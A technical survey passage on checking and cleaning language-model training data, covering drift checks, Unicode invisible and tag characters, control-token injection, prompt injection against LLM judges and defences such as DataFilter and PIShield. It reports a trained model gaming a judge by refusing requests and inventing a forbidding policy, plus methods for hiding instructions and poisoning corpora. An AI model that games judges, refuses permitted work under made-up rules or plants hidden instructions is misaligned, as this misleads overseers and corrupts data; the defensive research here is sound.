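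With Amazon's Deequ, an open-source library from 2018, engineers write their expectations as a "data unit test", a short piece of code that runs on each batch. Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues give an example with film trailers in *Deequ*. The test requires every trailer to last between 30 and 300 seconds, which catches a switch from seconds to milliseconds. It also permits only known genres, compares their shares with those in the training data, and limits the number of different films to the number that exist. If a batch fails, the pipeline can quarantine it and alert an engineer.

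Deequ and TFDV overlap a good deal, but TFDV's schema is a separate document that several datasets can share, while a Deequ test can include any function the engineer writes.

### Measuring drift

*Drift* is a change in the make-up of the data from one batch to the next. TFDV can measure it for fields with a fixed set of categories, such as language, by finding the category whose share changed most:

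d(p, q) = max |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i is the share of category i in the earlier batch and q_i is its share in the new batch. Suppose a corpus has three languages and the threshold is 0.05.

| Language | Earlier share | New share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Spanish | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| German | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The largest difference is 0.06, so the batch triggers an alert. TFDV also reports the category that changed most, so the result is easy to act on.

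A significance test is less useful on very large batches, because the larger the batches, the smaller the changes that count as significant. The test estimates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance if both batches came from the same source. With a million records in each batch, a fall in the English share from 0.900 to 0.899 would be significant at the usual 5% level, though it is unlikely to affect training. Whether a batch exceeds a limit on d depends only on the size of the change.

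Someone still has to choose that limit. TensorFlow's example uses 0.01. Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function*, which describes a database version of the same comparison, gives a default of 0.3. The fall in English would exceed the 0.01 limit but not the 0.3 one.

The measure can also miss large changes. If ten languages each lose 0.04 and ten others each gain 0.04, the new batch has a very different mix, yet d is only 0.04. A language can also lose 0.04 in every batch without triggering the alarm, a total of 0.20 after five batches. Comparing each batch with a fixed reference as well as with the previous batch would catch this slow decline.

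Drift checks can't detect a small number of poisoned records in a large corpus. Adding 250 records to a million changes any category's share by at most 250 / 1,000,250, or about 0.00025, which is 1/200 of the 0.05 threshold. A threshold low enough to catch that change would flag nearly every ordinary batch. In a customer's file of 10,000 records, the same 250 additions could change a share by up to 0.024. That would exceed TensorFlow's example threshold, but only if the poisoned records were concentrated in a category that the team measures.

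### When people switch off the alarms

Strict rules can fail because people stop paying attention to them. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this happening at Meta, where many models retrain on new data every few hours or days. A dataset there may have tens of thousands of columns, and at almost any time some of them are broken. Many of these faults do no harm because models can tolerate some errors.

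Meta's engineers received an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a column dropped by more than 30%. They silenced the alerts because so many were false alarms. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually gave up on the method.

With this many columns, significance tests have a similar problem. A team that tests 20,000 columns at the 5% level can expect about 1,000 false alarms per batch even when nothing has changed.

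Engineers can also defeat a type check without switching it off. Biessmann and colleagues report that engineers often declare numeric columns as text, because any value can be stored as text. The pipeline keeps running, but every value passes the check, including the wrong ones.

Meta already had schema checks, which Shankar and colleagues call "necessary but not sufficient". Testing the retrained model didn't solve the problem either, because the test data often came from the same faulty source, so a damaged model could pass. They therefore built a system called GATE to predict which batches would actually make a model worse:

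1. For each column, GATE computes six statistics per day, including the share of filled-in values, the average and the number of different values.
2. It measures how unusual each statistic is compared with recent days.
3. It groups columns that tend to change together and averages their scores, so that a fault affecting one or two columns doesn't trigger an alarm by itself.
4. It compares the day's scores with the most similar earlier days, and raises an alarm if even those are very different.

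The grouping helped engineers investigate a model whose performance had dropped for several days. Most of its about 10,000 columns had at least one unusual statistic, so checking them individually had not helped. The most unusual group contained many audio columns, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each with at least 20,000 columns and covering about a month. They compared it with an earlier method that also looks for unusual days, setting both to catch 90% of the bad days. GATE's precision was 2.9 times the earlier method's on one dataset and 1.3 times on the other, an average of 2.1. The larger gain was on the dataset with fewer bad days, which is the more common case at Meta. But that dataset had only about five to ten bad days, depending on the definition, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

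Shankar and colleagues define a bad day as one that makes the model perform noticeably worse. A backdoor may leave normal performance unchanged, so a poisoned batch could count as good. GATE's results therefore provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

### Deriving rules from the code

Another way to reduce false alarms is to test only what the training program needs. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) presents a system that uses a language model to work out those needs from the program's code. In its example, a travel company's program emails a discount to every customer with a completed booking. The program crashes if a completed booking has no email address, although other bookings may lack one. A tool that analyses only the data can easily miss this rule.

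PrismaDV summarises a sample of the data and finds the columns the program uses. It then lists the program's assumptions about those columns, with the relevant lines of code, and turns each assumption into a test. Finally, it discards any test that doesn't run or that fails on the sample, which the program is known to handle correctly. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds an interface where people can correct the assumptions before using the tests.

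The researchers evaluated PrismaDV on 60 programs and five datasets, with 25 deliberately damaged batches per dataset. This gave 1,500 combinations of program and batch. A combination counted as harmful only if the damage crashed the program or violated one of its assumptions. By this definition, 673 were harmful and 827 were harmless.

| Method | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
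|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ, automatic rules | 560 (83%) | 693 (84%) | 45% |
| TFDV, automatic schema | 456 (68%) | 475 (57%) | 49% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 368 (55%) | 112 (14%) | 77% |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 533 (79%) | 276 (33%) | 66% |

Deequ's automatic rules flagged harmful and harmless cases at almost the same rate, so their alarms didn't help engineers identify the harmful ones. PrismaDV was far better at telling the two apart. With GPT-5, it raised few false alarms but missed 45% of the harmful cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught nearly as many harmful cases as Deequ and raised 60% fewer false alarms.

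Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 77.4% for the GPT-5 version, which makes it look better than these counts do. They calculate F1 for accepting harmless batches, whereas the precision in the table is for catching harmful ones. A checker that accepted every batch would score about 71% by their method. When F1 is calculated for catching harmful batches, the GPT-5 version scores 64% and the Gemini version scores 72%.

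The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Deequ and TFDV, because it used their automatic rules without the human review those rules normally need. Language models wrote the 60 programs and people checked them, and the researchers chose some of the damage to break particular assumptions. Real programs and errors may give different results.

This approach is most useful for wide tables with hundreds of columns. A chat dataset has only a few fields, so someone can read the training code and write the schema by hand. PrismaDV's language model also receives a summary of the data, which can include text from the records, so it is safer to generate the tests from a sample the team already trusts.

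### Why a well-formed hostile record passes

A batch that passes has no empty answers, no counts out of range and no records over the length limit, but its content can still be false or harmful. The gardening records that teach a model to praise teapots pass, just as the advice on boiling eggs does, because they have the right roles in the right order and non-empty answers of normal length.

*When History Lies* (2026) presents a benchmark of how language models use tools when earlier parts of a conversation are misleading. The researchers added misleading material to ordinary conversations, leaving the original messages in place and in order. They then ran a structural check much like the one above, covering permitted roles, turn order, matching tool calls and results, and non-empty answers. Only conversations that passed could enter the benchmark, so all the misleading ones in it are well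 formed.

A schema restricts an attacker more in some fields than in others. The species field in the bird table allows 412 values, so an attacker can enter the wrong bird but can't write a sentence. The notes field allows almost any text of up to 1,000 characters. If the model doesn't need the notes, the simplest defence is to delete them. Deleting the free text isn't an option for a chat dataset, because the model is supposed to learn from it.

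A team can add a denylist of forbidden words to a text field, but Biessmann and colleagues note that people get around filters for adult language by misspelling words or replacing letters with digits. Text can also contain invisible characters, and a rule that only requires a non-empty answer may accept an answer made up entirely of them.

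## Cleaning characters, markup and control tokens

Unicode, the standard that almost all modern software uses for text, gives every character a number called a *code point*. The letter "a" is U+0061 in hexadecimal. A reviewer sees only the shapes on the screen, but a *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens for a language model, works on the code points or the bytes that store them. Two records can therefore look identical to a reviewer but produce different tokens.

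### Text that looks the same but isn't

Some characters take up no space on the screen. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) lists the common ones: the zero-width space (U+200B), non-joiner (U+200C), joiner (U+200D) and no-break space (U+FEFF). They show up in a hex editor, which displays a file's raw bytes.

Unicode's Tags block (U+E0000 to U+E007F) contains invisible counterparts of the ordinary keyboard characters, so it can hide whole sentences. Unicode created the block to mark the language of a text but has since deprecated that use. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared eight ways of hiding text in the descriptions of tools for AI agents. Only tag characters got past human review, because no mainstream terminal, chat program or code editor has a font that displays them.

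Other characters change the order of the text on screen. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so Unicode includes characters that control direction. After a right-to-left override (U+202E), a reader sees "stop" where the file contains "pots".

Letters from different alphabets can also look alike. The Unicode Consortium gives the examples of "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) in place of a Latin one, and "scope" spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters.

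A web page's styling can hide ordinary text by making it white on a white background, setting its size to zero or moving it off the screen. A program that reads the page's source still picks up the text.

Mixed encodings are usually accidental. Windows-1252, an older encoding, stores "é" as the single byte E9, while UTF-8, now the standard, uses two bytes, C3 A9. If a supplier joins two exports, the resulting file may contain both encodings. A program that reads the whole file as Windows-1252 will turn the UTF-8 "café" into "cafÃ©".

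Models learn from characters that people can't see. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) used such characters in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* to let authors detect whether a developer had trained on their work. They inserted invisible marks into documents, fine-tuned models on those documents and then prompted the models with the first part of each mark. With 40 marked documents, 4% of the training set, the models reproduced the rest of the mark at rates above 28% per document.

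They also tested 130 invisible characters on ten tokenisers. Nine registered all of them, and the tenth registered all but six. All 130 survived posting to LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, though at most 20 survived in a PDF. The researchers then rebuilt the cleaning pipelines of six well-known public corpora from their code and papers. Five pipelines removed none, and the sixth, the Pile's, removed seven. A newer pipeline may do better, but a team can't assume that ordinary quality filtering has removed these characters.

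### One string through the cleaning steps

Suppose a web page describes a small café at a nature reserve, and the text on the screen is "café 9 m²". The page's source contains more than that:

- opening markup: `<p>`
- text: U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+E0061 U+0301 U+0020 U+0039
- an HTML character reference: `&#8203;`
- text: U+0020 U+006D U+00B2
- closing markup: `</p>`

The "é" consists of a plain "e" (U+0065) and a separate accent (U+0301), with a tag character between them. The reference after the 9 is HTML for a zero-width space. The source uses 25 code points for nine visible characters.

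| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strict decoding | bytes 65 F3 A0 81 A1 CC 81 | U+0065 U+E0061 U+0301 |
| Normalisation | U+0065 U+E0061 U+0301 | no change |
| Removal | U+0065 U+E0061 U+0301 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| Text extraction | `&#8203;` | U+200B |
| Second removal | U+200B | nothing |
| Second normalisation | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 |

The tokeniser then receives U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 U+0020 U+0039 U+0020 U+006D U+00B2, which is one code point for each visible character.

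#### Strict decoding

Decoding turns bytes into code points. A strict decoder stops at any byte sequence the encoding doesn't allow, while a lenient one drops the bad bytes or replaces them with a placeholder. Dropping them is risky because it can join the text on either side into a word that wasn't there when an earlier check ran.

If a customer's file fails to decode, the team can ask which encoding the customer used. For a crawled page, it can try the encoding the page declares. Almost any sequence of bytes can be decoded as Windows-1252, so the absence of an error is weak evidence that Windows-1252 is the right encoding.

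#### Normalisation

Unicode often has several ways to store the same character, and *normalisation* converts them to one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms. NFD splits accented letters into a letter and its accents and puts the accents in a fixed order. NFC does the same and then recombines them where it can. NFKD and NFKC also replace special versions of characters, such as superscripts, with plain ones.

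NFC is the safest default for training text. It leaves ASCII text unchanged and changes most other text very little. In the example, it has no effect at first because the tag character separates the "e" from its accent. Once that character is removed, the text is no longer in NFC, so the program has to normalise it again. Joining two normalised pieces of text can also produce text that is not in NFC.

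#### Removal and flagging

The program then removes characters the team doesn't allow and flags any that need a decision. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised version and logging every code point the program dropped or changed. The team needs this log because the cleaned text no longer shows that anyone hid something in it.

Removing invisible characters also deletes marks like those of Li and colleagues. If the characters recur at regular intervals, someone may have inserted them to track the document, and the team should check that it has permission to use the text before deleting them.

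#### Extraction from markup

An HTML parser removes the markup and turns character references into characters. In the example, this creates a zero-width space after the first removal step has run, so a team has to repeat removal and normalisation after parsing. It could skip the first round, but it would lose some evidence about the source.

Text hidden by styling is harder to find because it depends on how a browser would display the page. A parser can drop elements that the page's source labels as hidden with little computation. But colours and positions often depend on separate style files and scripts, so finding all the hidden text requires loading the page in an isolated browser and comparing the displayed text with the extractor's output.

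Many pages hide text for good reasons. Collapsed answers on a help page, image descriptions and labels for screen readers can all be useful training data. Flagging long hidden passages therefore makes more sense than deleting all invisible text. HTML comments need their own rule, since some extractors keep them.

### What cleaning can damage

NFKC removes a lot of variation in one step. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, combined it with deleting zero-width characters and replacing 47 look-alike characters. This restored, byte for byte, 97% of the documents altered with zero-width characters. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had changed characters already in the originals.

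Those changes are serious for some records. NFKC turns x² into x2 and 10² into 102. It also turns "2¼ cups of flour" into "21/4 cups of flour", because it expands the fraction without adding a space. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". They are better suited to fields with a restricted set of characters, or to a temporary copy used for searching and removing duplicates.

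Deleting every zero-width character is also harmful. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a Persian example in which the sequence U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 U+0627 U+06CC means "names", but adding a zero-width non-joiner after the fourth character changes the meaning to "a letter". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner, and "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala is unacceptable without its zero-width joiner. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which tests whether models follow invisible instructions, notes that joiners also hold some emoji together. Without them, a family emoji may split into separate people.

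Under the Consortium's rules, a non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect in a script such as Arabic. A joiner or a non-joiner may follow a virama, a sign in Indic scripts that suppresses a vowel, if a few further conditions hold. The rules are written for names such as web addresses, so a team that applies them to general text has to add exceptions, including one for emoji.

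Look-alike letters need different treatment because NFKC doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a". The Consortium publishes a separate table of look-alikes, which has about 6,565 characters according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The table and NFKC treat some characters differently, such as the long "s" of old books, which becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" in the table. Programs use the table to convert two strings to a common form and check whether they match, as when a supplier's web address resembles an approved one. The Consortium says that the converted strings are not for display. They are also unsuitable for training, because replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would corrupt every Russian document in the corpus.

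A more useful test for running text is to check for words that mix alphabets. The program lists the scripts that each letter can belong to and finds those that all the letters share. The altered "paypal" contains Latin and Cyrillic letters that share no script, so the program flags it. Japanese normally mixes several scripts, so the Consortium's method counts them as one writing system. The all-Cyrillic "scope" passes because its letters share a script.

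| Characters | Usual treatment | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | remove and flag | keep in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Zero-width space | remove | keep in Thai, Khmer and Burmese, where it can mark word breaks |
| Joiner and non-joiner | remove between Latin letters | keep in Persian, Indic scripts and emoji where they affect the display |
| Direction overrides | flag | keep in reviewed examples about text direction |
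| Direction marks | keep in Arabic and Hebrew | remove from text entirely in Latin letters |
| Words mixing Latin and Cyrillic | flag | keep in language lessons and reviewed security texts |
| Superscripts and fractions | keep | convert only in search copies |

The treatment should also depend on the field. In the birdwatching table, a program can apply NFKC to the species name before comparing it with the list, then store the listed name. It should change the notes less, because people may write them in any language.

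Source code needs the most caution, since a test for a text editor may contain a direction override on purpose, and removing it would break the test. Security articles may also include such characters on purpose. A team can review these records with each invisible character shown as its code point, then keep them unchanged. If nobody has time to review them, excluding the records is better than training on a silently altered program.

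### Control tokens in submitted text

Each control token, or boundary marker, has a reserved number in the tokeniser's vocabulary, and documentation represents it with a short string that anyone can type. Suppose a user pastes the string for the marker of an assistant's turn into a chatbot and asks what it does. If the conversation later becomes a training record, the tokeniser may convert the pasted string into a real control token.

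If a user's message quotes the control tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, the message appears to end there, with the rest of the question in the assistant's turn. Developers often train chat models only on the assistant's turns, so a training program that finds those turns by their control tokens would teach the model to produce the user's words. The end-of-document marker causes a similar problem in pretraining, because a programming tutorial that quotes it would look like two documents.

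#### Treating a marker as plain text

The tokeniser can avoid this by splitting the string into ordinary tokens. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3 model, where the same marker can become either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares turning such text into a reserved token to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs a user's text as a command.

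Tokenisers differ in what they do by default when text contains a marker. OpenAI's tiktoken library raises an error, which is safe, but one programming tutorial that contains a marker could stop a whole job. MaxText, a library for training language models, and PyTorch's fine-tuning library both convert the marker to ordinary tokens. According to the *Tokenizer* documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library, its tokenisers produce the reserved token unless the programmer turns on *split_special_tokens*. Qwen's tokeniser used to treat markers as plain text, but according to Qwen's *tokenization note*, the developers changed this default because it conflicted with common practice.

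The option must apply only to the submitted text. If a program first assembles the whole conversation into one string, the tokeniser cannot distinguish the real markers from the pasted ones, and splitting would affect both. Mistral's *Control Tokens* describes a better method, in which the program tokenises each message separately and then adds the reserved numbers around it. No string that a user types can become a control token, because the program never creates control tokens from text.

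#### How much the reserved token matters

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured the added effect of the reserved token. They gave models tool results containing a forged turn with an instruction, and compared the same text encoded with reserved tokens and with ordinary ones. A control condition kept the reserved tokens but matched the number of extra tokens.

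On one set of 400 cases, Llama 3.1 followed the instruction 98% of the time with the reserved tokens and 40% with ordinary ones. The difference from the control condition was 39 to 66 percentage points for three of the four model families, but at most 8 points for Qwen3-8B, which mostly recognised the forged turn from its text.

The researchers' explanation is that reserved tokens appear only at genuine boundaries during training, so a model learns to treat them as the start of a new turn. If so, a dataset with imitation boundaries would give the model contradictory examples. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it because they studied how models read text after training.

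Ordinary tokens don't protect an LLM judge from a determined attacker. Zhan and colleagues searched more than 100 alternative spellings per model, and the best one's success rate came within 2 to 12 points of the rate with no defence. But with the right tokeniser settings, submitted text can't create a real turn boundary in the training program, however the attacker spells it.

The settings need testing, because *split_special_tokens* splits only tokens that the tokeniser's configuration declares "special". Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which had 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 models, the option did not split markers for tool use or reasoning. A team can test its own tokeniser by encoding every added marker as submitted text and checking that the output contains no reserved numbers.

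Zhan and colleagues' solution was to encode submitted text with a copy of the tokeniser that doesn't look for markers. This method changed nothing in 562 ordinary tool results, and decoding always returned the original bytes. A shortcut that bypassed more of the tokeniser worked on simple markers but lost accents and emoji.

#### Why deletion is worse

Deleting the marker loses information. A guide to chat formats would have gaps where its examples should be, and nobody could tell from the cleaned text what had been removed. Encoding the marker as plain text uses a few extra tokens but keeps the guide intact.

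Deletion can also create the string it is meant to remove. Deleting "cat" once from "ccatat" leaves "cat". Repeating the deletion until nothing changes fixes this, but the program still needs a complete list of markers for each model that will use the data.

HTML escaping, the usual defence for web pages, isn't a good substitute. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines the assumption that it also protects the boundaries in a prompt. Escaping rewrites angle brackets but not square ones, so it can miss markers that use square brackets. It also leaves the rewritten symbols in the training text.

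### Checking what the trainer will see

Any cleaning step can invalidate an earlier check. For instance, removing invisible characters can empty an answer that has passed the check for empty answers. NFKC normalisation expands the Arabic character U+FDFA into 18 characters, so a record that has passed the length check may then exceed the limit.

The checks that decide whether a record enters the corpus must therefore run on exactly what the training program will receive. The team finishes all the cleaning first, then repeats the schema test and stores a hash of the cleaned record. If the record changes later, the team runs the checks again. The raw version is still worth scanning for signs of hidden text, but passing that scan doesn't mean the cleaned version will pass.

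The tokeniser can also change text. When tiktoken encodes ordinary text, it replaces certain invalid code points without raising an error. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing that the tokeniser used for checking handles unusual characters the same way as the one used in production. Another simple test is to decode the final tokens and compare the result with the approved text, allowing for the control tokens that the training program added. The team also needs to use one fixed version of its Unicode software, because an older version can't normalise characters that were added to the standard later.

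Images have the same problem when the training program shrinks them. If the program reduces a photograph from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 224 by 224, the simplest resizing method keeps about one pixel in 320. A reviewer looking at the original mostly sees pixels that never reach the model, and someone who controls the few that do can make the small image show something else. This also happens by accident, as when fine barring on a feather turns into broad false stripes. The team should resize the image with the training program's own code and settings, review the small version, and store that version for training.

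## Instructions planted in records that a language model will read

After cleaning, many records go to a language model. Models score their quality, and now also label them, translate them and rewrite rough web text as better prose. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists labelling data, filtering noisy inputs and verifying annotations among the jobs of an LLM judge. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes work that uses a judge to help decide which examples to delete as mislabelled.

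All these jobs are open to prompt injection, so a supplier can add a sentence asking for a high quality score. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites earlier work on a similar attack in academic publishing, where hidden instructions in submitted papers led language models to inflate their review ratings. Removing hidden characters doesn't solve the problem, because a model can also follow visible instructions.

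### Effects on the preparation step and on the trained model

If a judge obeys a request for a high score, a poor page enters the corpus, but that page alone will hardly change the trained model. The attacker gains something lasting only if the page also contains material that affects training, such as the gardening answers that praise teapots.

Translation and rewriting are riskier because the model's output becomes the training record. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of models that reformat documents, includes planted instructions to do a different task or to leave out required information. Omissions are hard to notice because the new record can look complete and contain no trace of the instruction.

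The trained model can also learn something false when the preparation step works as intended. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text in web documents, none of it addressed to the model that would process it, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one thing was better than a similar one survived in 65.3% of 300 documents, while random characters and word-for-word repetitions survived in about 1%. A defence against prompt injection would not have helped, because a good rewriter keeps the meaning of a text, including its false claims.

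A quality score can miss malicious records even when no planted instruction has influenced it. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) found that quality-based selection removed openly harmful examples but did not reliably catch malicious ones that looked harmless.

### Why a ban on instructions fails

A rule that rejects every record containing an instruction would empty most fine-tuning sets, because their records usually begin with one. It would also remove cookbooks, manuals, code comments such as "do not edit this file by hand", and articles about prompt injection. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) is a dataset of attacks collected through a public challenge to trick an email assistant. A developer might want to train a detector on it. A language model sorted the emails into clear instructions, unclear cases and emails with no injection, so reading attacks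 was part of its task.

A better test asks whom the instruction addresses and whether it departs from the record's role.

| Text in the record | Whom it addresses | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A cookbook says to boil an egg for eight minutes | a human reader | keep |
| A user in a chat record asks for a two-line summary of a letter | the assistant in that conversation | keep |
| A security article quotes a planted instruction | a model in the article's example | keep after review |
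| A recipe asks AI raters to award full marks | the model preparing the data | quarantine |

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds part of this test into a detector. The detector sorts text into three classes: text with an instruction that conflicts with the model's task, text with one that fits the task, and text with no instruction. It does this using the model's attention, a set of numbers describing how strongly each token in the text draws on each token in the task.

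The researchers trained the detector on artificial examples from eight fields, such as shopping and teaching, and tested it on assistants that were not in the training data. The better of its two versions had average error rates of at most about 3%. On a separate benchmark, it wrongly flagged up to 6% of harmless texts and missed up to 5% of attacks, depending on the underlying model. When the researchers optimised attacks against the simpler version, it went from missing none to missing 5–8%, but the altered attacks succeeded only 17–20% of the time on an undefended model, down from 41–49%.

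### Scoring with a fixed set of outputs

For simple ratings, a small classifier can replace the general model. It returns only a number or a label, and it has never learned to follow instructions. FineWeb-Edu, a public web corpus, uses a classifier with 110 million parameters to rate a page's educational value from 0 to 5. The classifier learned to imitate a large language model's ratings of a sample of pages.

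Suppose a team keeps pages that score at least 3, and a shop submits a thin advertisement for kingfisher mugs that should score 1. The table shows how each way of scoring it could go wrong.

| Version of the page | General LLM judge | Fixed-output classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original advertisement | returns 1 | returns about 1 |
| With a request for the top score | may return 5 | treats the request as more words, so the score may shift slightly |
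| With a request to answer in rhyme | may return a couplet and no score | still returns a number |
| Reworded to sound like an encyclopedia | may overrate it | may return 3 and admit it |

If the judge can answer only with a whole number from 0 to 5, a planted instruction can't make it write the couplet but can still make it give an undeserved 5. The team should also put only one record in each prompt. If a judge rates 20 pages at once, the mug advertisement could include an instruction to mark down the other 19.

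*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) measured the classifier's weakness in the last row. A language model reworded 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information, and the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, between 5% and just over 7% of the reworded pages reached a threshold of 3 although the originals had not.

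Some of the error came from the language model that supplied the labels. On 100 pages, its ratings averaged 0.77 points higher than those of human annotators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewording, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. A planted instruction could also cause the model to mislabel a page, and the classifier would then learn from the wrong label. People can check a sample of labels much more easily than a whole corpus.

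*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives examples in which swapping only a few words misleads a scoring model while leaving the text readable. A classifier is still safer than a general model for a task it can do, because the worst it can return is a wrong score, whereas a general model may also write false text into the record or its label.

### Separating the task from the data

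For jobs that need a general model, such as translation, the developer can either put markers around the record and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, or repeat the task after the record. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does jobs such as managing email while reading text that may contain planted instructions. An attack succeeds if the assistant takes the harmful action the attacker wanted.

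The researchers also tested their own filter, DataFilter, and PromptArmor, which uses another general model to find and remove planted instructions. In the adaptive test, a language model kept rewriting the attack using information about the defence.

| Defence | Success of the best of four standard attacks | Tasks completed with no attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% | 100% |
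| Markers around the data | 32.1% | 77.3% | 99% |
| Task repeated after the data | 21.8% | 82.5% | 95% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 72.2% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% | 83% |

Repeating the task is worth doing because it adds almost no overhead and halved the success rate of the standard attacks, but it gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack. Markers were less effective. On another benchmark, they reduced the success rate of a simple attack on Llama 3.1 8B only from 71.4% to 67.3%.

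In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to win high scores from an LLM judge. They formatted the judge's prompt to resist manipulation and added a rule against answers written to win high scores. The model still won high scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a policy that forbade it and then declaring the refusal appropriate. When GPT-4.1 judged creative writing, the trained model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

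The model discovered this strategy over a huge number of scored attempts, which someone who submits a web page doesn't normally get. But the strategy shows that text can mislead a judge just by asserting that the answer is good, without giving the judge an order. A detector that looks for instructions could miss such text.

Training the model to separate task and data gives stronger protection. StruQ fine-tunes a model to recognise separate places for instructions and data. SecAlign trains it on pairs of responses, one that the defender wants and one to avoid. Wang and colleagues note that such training can work well with little loss of usefulness, but it requires access to the model's weights. A data team that runs an open model as its judge has that access, but the team also needs tokeniser settings that stop a record from creating a real turn boundary.

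### Detectors based on internal features

A detector can look for signs of an instruction in the numbers that a model computes while reading. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The model reads the text but doesn't write an answer.
2. The program copies the model's internal vector for the last token at one chosen layer. This vector combines information from all the earlier tokens.
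3. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, turns the vector into a probability that the text contains a planted instruction.

The training set had 20,000 texts. Half were clean passages from Wikipedia and from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning set that pairs instructions with material to work on. The other half were similar texts with an Alpaca instruction inserted. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out examples.

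The detector PIShield wrongly flagged an average of 0.5% of texts on six clean benchmarks and missed 1.4% of attacks on eight malicious ones. Meta's PromptGuard wrongly flagged 40.3% of texts and missed 8.7% of attacks. PIGuard wrongly flagged only 0.7% of texts but missed 70.2% of attacks. At about 0.033 seconds per text, PIShield would take more than a year to check a billion pages on one machine.

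Zou and colleagues also gave an attacker full access to the model and the classifier. The attacker adjusted the planted text for 100 rounds to evade detection while still controlling the model. PIShield missed at most 2% of these attacks. The researchers suggest the wording needed to make a model follow an instruction also makes the instruction easier to detect. This result is encouraging, but PIShield isn't necessarily a stronger defence than DataFilter, because the attack that beat DataFilter 83% of the time used a different search method.

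The false positive rate would be higher for some kinds of record. PIShield detects instructions without knowing the model's task, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag legitimate ones. It would probably flag most user messages in a chat dataset, and cookbooks and manuals in a web crawl would also cause false alarms. It suits fields that shouldn't contain instructions at all, such as the notes on bird sightings.

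### Filters that remove the planted part

DataFilter is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that receives the task and the untrusted text, then reproduces the text without the planted instruction. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 Alpaca examples, each in a clean form and with three kinds of simulated attack. They put the attack at the start of the text in 20% of cases, at the end in 20%, and in between in the rest.

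An early version of the filter, which wasn't given the assistant's task, stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo but also deleted many harmless instructions. The final version, which was given the task as context, reduced average attack success across three benchmarks from over 40% to about 2% and lowered usefulness by about one percentage point. Attacks that people wrote specifically to fool the filter succeeded at most 1% of the time. The automated search was far more successful, and some of the attacks it found were disguised as a necessary step in the assistant's task.

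In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) used a smaller model that can't follow instructions itself. The model labels each token as part of an instruction to an AI or not, and a program deletes the tokens labelled as instructions. The basic version was trained on 4,000 harmless samples in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions addressed to an AI but not those for human readers.

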